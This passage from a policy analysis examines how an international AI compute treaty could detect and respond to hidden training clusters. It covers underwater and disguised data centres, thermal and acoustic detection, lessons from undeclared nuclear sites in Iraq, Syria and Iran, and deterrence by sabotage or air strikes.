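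By 2040 in the scenario, both governments are very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to better lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without exposing secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks the governments would very likely detect a project of this size even without the new technology, but it is less sure. So confidence that no covert project exists in the plan's final years depends partly on inventions that may not arrive.

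### Dry tinder and dismantled factories

Plan A would leave an enormous amount of compute in place while holding back research that could use it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that if the agreement broke down, developers could turn all of this compute to AI research at once, and progress could become explosively fast.

Plan A proposes deterring violations with a threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would keep working only while China sent them encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country caught the other breaking the agreement, it would destroy the other's data centres and stop the messages.

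Forethought doubts that governments could detect violations quickly and reliably enough for this. A hidden cluster is especially hard, because governments might spend years only about 88% sure that it exists. A president might hesitate to bomb another country's data centres on a strong suspicion, and the other government would know that. The bombing would also miss the hidden cluster, because China probably wouldn't have put it in Canada. China would lose only its legal compute, though that might be enough to deter it.

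In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic suggests that governments destroy a large part of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and lithography machines that make them. If the agreement then collapsed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again.

The AI Futures Project replies that dismantling the world's AI clusters would make a hidden one more valuable. In Plan A's world, a covert project with 100,000 chips would have 0.05% of the compute, which would give it little advantage. If everyone else had dismantled their clusters, the same project might have the most powerful one in the world. It might spend the 2030s making algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient, and by 2040 be a few years from automating AI research.

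The critic replies that governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories would probably not want a covert project, and that spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding one. Most chips might fail within about five years, and the owner could not buy replacements. A hidden AI would also need robots and factories to turn its abilities into power, and other countries would notice those. In Plan A's world, the factories, robots and legal data centres already exist, so a secretly developed AI would have much more to take over.

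The point about failing chips is the most convincing because it does not depend on anyone's motives. But MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last, and the owner could keep spares. The point about fear is weaker because, as another participant notes, each government could gain power from an AI slightly more capable than the agreement allows, even if both thought AI very dangerous. The AI Futures Project does not think it is obvious which plan would work better if there were a hidden cluster.

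The MIRI draft falls between these two plans. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be far from the largest in the world. But its operators could carry out large training runs that the treaty forbids everywhere else.

### A cluster on the seabed

Analysts who look for data centres in satellite images rely heavily on spotting cooling equipment. An undersea data centre would not need rooftop cooling equipment. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could train a frontier model in one and who would notice.

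An underwater data centre is a sealed capsule of servers on the seabed. A cable from the shore carries power and data, and seawater cools the servers. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander has two commercial capsules off Hainan with about 400 servers each.

Teague and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts. They assume it would be split among 75 to 100 underwater capsules of 2 megawatts each. No independently verified underwater capsule has reached 2 megawatts. Microsoft's drew 0.24 megawatts, and the whole cluster would need over 600 times as much. Submarine cables could supply the power, since they already carry gigawatts, and cooling is easier underwater than on land.

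Repairs are much harder underwater. Microsoft lost fewer than 1% of its underwater servers in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but those servers contained no AI chips and were not training one large model together. The sealed capsule protects against corrosion and technicians' mistakes, but not against the faults in optical links that often interrupt training.

When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many would need no physical repair, but some would need a person to replug or clean a part. A state could instead install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays. Teague and colleagues conclude that this would make sense only for an owner who valued secrecy far above cost and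 speed.

### What sensors could detect

Heat is the most obvious sign to look for, since nearly all the electricity ends up in the water. Teague and colleagues give an example for calm water, such as a lake or a sheltered inlet. They suppose that 150 megawatts of heat spreads across a band of water 300 metres wide and 35 metres deep, which drifts past at half a centimetre a second:

- water passing the cluster: 0.005 × 300 × 35 = 52.5 cubic metres a second
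- power needed to warm that flow by 1 °C: 52.5 × 4.18 million joules ≈ 219 megawatts
- temperature rise: 150 ÷ 219 ≈ 0.68 °C

In summer, when only the top 10 metres of water may mix, the temperature would rise by about 2.4 °C. Natural variations in the calmer parts of the ocean are 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so Teague and colleagues conclude that satellites might detect a cluster in still water. On most open coasts, currents would dilute the heat until it could not be distinguished from natural variations.

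The 0.68 °C figure is less conclusive than it looks because it applies to lakes and inlets, while the comparison figures come from ocean basins. A shallow bay can easily warm by more than that on a sunny day. The calculation also leaves out heat lost to the air. But a warm patch that stayed in the same place through every season would be suspicious even if it were faint.

Satellites are not ideal for the job either. The cluster would cover about 1.7 to 9 hectares, and one pixel of a Landsat thermal image covers one hectare. SatVu's newer satellite takes much sharper images, but in a part of the infrared that is less suitable for measuring exact sea temperatures. Korean researchers tracked warm water from a nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant was far larger and released its water at the surface.

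Sound would be slightly more useful. The cluster's transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the country's electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that together they would be quieter than one offshore wind turbine, and that an underwater microphone could pick them up from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so a foreign navy would probably have to place its microphones inside them. The US Navy's long-range listening network would help little because it relies on sound travelling through deep water.

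A hum at that pitch would not prove much, since ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce it too. To confirm that the source was a data centre, investigators would probably need to send a small robot submarine with sonar, and an alert navy might well detect it. Teague and colleagues therefore suggest that a treaty expressly allow seabed microphones and underwater surveys. A government that refused would draw suspicion, although it might only want to keep foreign sensors away from its submarines.

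These estimates have large margins of error. Nobody has measured the heat or noise of an underwater cluster of this size, and the noise estimate could be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction.

### Why building and repairs are the exposed stages

Satellite cameras and radar cannot detect a working data centre 35 metres underwater, but they can detect its construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the capsules would need similar shipyards. The world has around 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the necessary power cables. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions, and analysts can use radar images to find a ship that has switched its transponder off.

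An order for 75 or more large pressure vessels would be hard to explain, and so would a heavy power cable that led to nothing on the surface. Repairs would give searchers more chances to find the cluster, because ships would have to keep returning to the same spot. Teague and colleagues think the cluster is much more likely to be detected at these stages than while it is running undisturbed.

But the searchers have to be watching at the right time. A state could finish the cable before the agreement began, or the work could look like an ordinary commercial project. The advantage might also fade if companies began making underwater capsules in large numbers for legitimate customers.

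### Underground and disguised sites

Teague and colleagues think a state is unlikely to choose the seabed, mainly because it has easier options on land. In an underground data centre, technicians can walk up to a broken server. In an ordinary-looking industrial building, deliveries and staff attract no attention, and construction needs no unusual ships or shipyards. Both kinds of site are much easier to build in secret than a seabed cluster, though they may be easier to detect once they are running.

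This ranking seems right, but Teague and colleagues support only half of it with calculations. They estimate heat, noise and construction activity for the seabed, but compare the land sites by judgement. Separate studies would need to estimate how much heat would escape from an underground cluster of the same size and how often analysts would mistake a disguised one for a factory.

Satellite companies keep their old images, which gives searchers an advantage on land that they lack at sea. If an informant names a building years later, analysts can look back at its construction, including any work from before the agreement. The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes that China has only one year to prepare, but a government that expected an agreement could begin earlier. The archived images might then be the only public evidence of what it had built.

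## Undeclared nuclear plants, and what follows when a hidden site is found

Governments have searched for hidden nuclear plants for decades, and most proposals for a compute treaty borrow from that experience. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check that none of it goes missing. Much of their work concerns enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power stations need uranium enriched to 5% or less, while bombs usually need about 90%.

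Four cases show what happened when a country kept a plant off the books. The dates in the third column are partly disputed.

| Site | How outsiders found it | Time hidden | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret enrichment plants | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | Most of a decade | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment) | Exiled opposition group, 2002 | About two years | Talks, sanctions, sabotage, bombing |
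| Dair Alzour, Syria (reactor) | Foreign intelligence | Up to six years | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
| Fordow, Iran (enrichment) | Foreign intelligence, 2009 | Two to seven years | Inspections, sanctions, a deal, bombing |

Routine inspections found none of them.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked what countries had declared. Iraq admitted inspectors to its research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but hid enrichment equipment at the same complex. According to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities*, Iraq set up ten major nuclear installations in the 1970s and 1980s and used more than 20 factories to equip them. The secret enrichment programme began after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

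Inspectors could search Iraq properly only after it lost a war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to take charge of dismantling Iraq's weapons programme, according to Mayhew (2023). Iraq stripped the equipment out of its plants and hid it, and in June its officials turned inspectors away, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The inspectors still found the huge magnets that Iraq used to enrich uranium. Iraq issued a fuller declaration on July 7 but kept lying about its weapons laboratory and its centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that also enrich uranium), according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

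Inspectors in Iraq got more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents only after General Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, defected in 1995. Iraq handed over 17 tonnes of special high-strength steel at the same time, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Before the defection, the inspectors had worked in the defeated country for four years with far more power than any treaty would give them.

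The failure in Iraq led to a five-year review and, in 1997, to a new model agreement called the Additional Protocol, as *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes. A country that accepts it must report much more about its nuclear activities. Inspectors can also visit sites that hold no nuclear material but may be related to a nuclear programme, according to FDD (2022). The IAEA also began to assess each country as a whole instead of one facility at a time. Under a separate reform, a country must report a new plant as soon as its government decides to build it. The old deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

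The protocol is voluntary, however. About 137 countries had brought it into force by 2021, but Syria had not, and Iran was not applying it when Fordow was revealed. The MIRI draft makes its inspection powers a condition of membership, so members could not opt out of them. But this also gives a country with something to hide another reason not to join.

### The reactor in Syria

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The following June, the IAEA told its members of allegations that the building was an unfinished reactor built with North Korean help. By then Syria had cleared the site and buried what was left. The IAEA regrets in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) that nobody shared this information in time and that force was used before it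 could establish the facts.

Syria claimed the building had been for missiles. The IAEA's case against this claim relied heavily on evidence of cooling, much as Epoch AI's estimates for data centres do. Pumps and pipes had carried enough river water to the building to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, and a missile building would not have needed them. Inspectors also found uranium particles in June 2008, even though Syria had levelled the site. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely.

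In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Several non-aligned countries objected that "very likely" was too weak to justify finding a breach. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the agency told them that its experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification. According to The Daily Beast, the IAEA's 35-member board voted 17 to 6 in June to report Syria to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting against. The Council took no action.

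The bombing ended the reactor project within a night, but it also destroyed much of the evidence that might have persuaded other governments.

### Natanz, Fordow and the wars with Iran

An exiled opposition group publicised Natanz in August 2002. Iran agreed to a visit that October but did not receive the IAEA's director general until February 2003, according to the IAEA (2003). Iran then described a nearly complete pilot enrichment plant and a much larger one under construction. Under the 180-day rule, building them in secret was not necessarily a breach. But the findings reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports* show that Iran had failed to report nuclear material, how it processed the material and where.

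The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure. The sanctions did not stop the work, and by November 2009 Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges at Natanz, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). The following year a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of them.

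Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, a uranium enrichment site inside a mountain near Qom, on September 21, 2009. Four days later the United States, Britain and France made the site public, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). Inspectors found a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges, at an advanced stage of construction but with none installed yet. Iran had broken the newer rule on early notice, which it had accepted in 2003 and stopped applying in 2007.

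Nobody has settled when Iran began building the plant. Iran says it began in late 2007, but satellite images show construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. FDD (2019), relying on Iranian files that Israel seized in 2018, dates the plant to as early as 2002. Brannan, in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, argues that the early tunnels probably had another purpose and that work on the enrichment plant began after January 2006. The archived images helped date the digging but not identify what the tunnels were for. Searchers would have the same difficulty identifying an underground data centre.

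Iran said it built Fordow as a backup because others were threatening to bomb Natanz. That may not be the whole truth, but such threats could plausibly lead a country to build a hidden backup. After learning of Fordow, the IAEA became less confident that Iran had no other hidden sites.

A 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from most sanctions, but the United States left it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later American aircraft bombed Fordow. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that a second war began on February 28, 2026, and that more strikes hit nuclear sites.

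Inspectors know much less about Iran's nuclear program than they did before the 2025 bombing. Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed sites, and Murphy reports that last quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. They have lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade.

IAEA inspectors have also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

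The United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical obstacle to inspections and accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador replies that holding Iran responsible amounts to blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Whoever is right, a government that expects more air raids has a reason not to show foreigners what survived. The owner of a bombed AI cluster would have the same reason, and could move the surviving racks by lorry.

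### From finding a site to doing something about it

In the Syrian and Iranian cases, governments took far longer to agree on a response than a forbidden training run would last:

- from the exposure of Natanz to the first UN sanctions: 4 years and 4 months
- from the bombing in Syria to the board's finding of a breach: 3 years and 9 months
- for 100,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP: 29 days
- for 100,000 H100s to reach 10^27 FLOP: about 10 months

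These delays did less harm than they might have, because a country needs years to build an enrichment plant and fill it with centrifuges. A trained model is much harder to destroy than a plant because it is easy to copy, so governments would have to stop the training while it was under way. To act in time, they would need to agree on a response before they found a hidden cluster.

Wasil and colleagues leave the choice of responses to future work. The MIRI draft requires a country accused of a breach to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. These deadlines bind only the accused country, and the Executive Council has no deadline for its own decision.

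### Graduated measures in the MIRI draft

If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

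The draft treaty allows an attack only if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the attack must be proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate. Similar treaties usually leave the threat of force implicit, but Scher and colleagues think an explicit threat deters better and is easier to limit.

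A member would not need the council's permission to attack. The council would review the action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. An inspection, however, would need the council's approval in advance. A government would therefore need less agreement from others to bomb a suspected data centre than to inspect it, which seems the wrong way round.

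The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat countries that defy a compute ban. Neither is very encouraging. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Iran has no known weapon, but it kept enriching uranium for many years after its Natanz plant was exposed. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and by that standard a ban would fail completely if even one country defied it as successfully as North Korea did.

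### Sabotage and air strikes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that deterrence could work without a treaty. A state that saw a rival close to AI dominance would feel threatened and sabotage the project, and the rival, knowing this, would hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The attacker could start by spying and quietly spoiling training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

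This kind of deterrence works better against large, visible projects than hidden ones. Stuxnet reportedly reached machines at Natanz that had no internet connection, so isolation is not a complete defence. But its makers knew where Natanz was and which machines it used. A government that doubts that a rival could find its cluster has little reason to hold back.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, went further in a 2023 essay for *Time*. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and for tracking every AI chip sold. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a cluster by airstrike if a country outside the agreement built one. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He ranked preventing human extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons.

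### Escalation, false alarms and nuclear powers

Critics of such plans can point out that a limited strike may escalate. Syria did not retaliate in 2007, but Iran fought a 12-day war in 2025, and another war followed within nine months. Defenders reply that publishing the rules and taking a series of milder steps first would make strikes rarer and less alarming. The MIRI draft's promise not to retaliate might restrain members, but it would not bind a country outside the treaty.

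A government could also attack the wrong building. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of a revived nuclear programme that did not exist, although inspectors had reported finding no evidence of one. The evidence for a hidden cluster would often be weaker than the evidence about Dair Alzour, because lawful and forbidden data centres look alike. The IAEA accepts that absolute proof is impossible and that it must draw reasonable inferences.

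The best response to a suspected site is to demand an inspection first and treat a refusal as evidence. If there is no time for that, a government could at least choose a reversible measure. If the building turns out to be a bitcoin mine, cutting its electricity for a week does far less harm than bombing it.

The hardest cases would involve nuclear powers. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when others attacked them, but the United States and China, the countries most able to build a large secret cluster, both have them. Yudkowsky argues that a government should accept even the risk of nuclear war, because superintelligence would kill everyone. This argument holds only if the government is confident that the cluster would otherwise produce superintelligence. Few governments are likely to be that confident, and those that doubt it would see the strike as the greater danger.

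The MIRI draft's low thresholds make this worse, because a training run that only matched existing models could count as an attempt to build superintelligence. No government should risk nuclear war over another model like those. The draft requires proportionality, which would probably rule out a strike in such a case. But an enforcer would still have to judge from outside how dangerous a particular run was, and the compute threshold was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

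### How chips differ from uranium

Uranium leaves traces that are hard to remove. Inspectors in Syria found particles even after the government had razed the building and removed much of its contents. The particles can also show what a plant has been doing. Samples from Natanz contained uranium enriched to at most 4.4%, which was consistent with Iran's declared limit of 5%. Chips leave no comparable traces, so once the owner had removed the racks, inspectors would find an empty hall with good cooling and could not use samples to determine whether the chips had trained a forbidden model or served customers.

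Chips also have far wider civilian use than centrifuges. Finding thousands of centrifuges in a building is strong evidence of enrichment, because few buildings have a lawful reason to contain them. Tens of thousands of data centres lawfully contain servers, so an enforcer would have to clear many more innocent sites. Sanctions on chips would also hurt hospitals, banks and universities in the target country.

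In other ways chips are easier to control. Iraq could make much of its programme's equipment in its own factories, but a country under sanctions, other than China, could hardly make its own advanced AI chips. Chips are also easier to count than uranium. Between November 2008 and October 2009, the IAEA measured 10,412 kg of uranium gas going into the centrifuges at Natanz and 9,894 kg coming out. It attributed the difference of 518 kg, about 5%, mainly to material that stayed in the equipment. A chip registry would have no such margin of error, because chips are separate items with serial numbers.

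Chips also lose their value quickly, whereas Iran's missing uranium will be as useful for a bomb in 20 years as it is today. This helps an enforcer who can wait, but a large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run long before its chips wore out, and the finished model would not wear out. Chips become obsolete only because manufacturers keep making better ones, so the MIRI draft's ban on research into better chips would keep hidden chips competitive until they broke.
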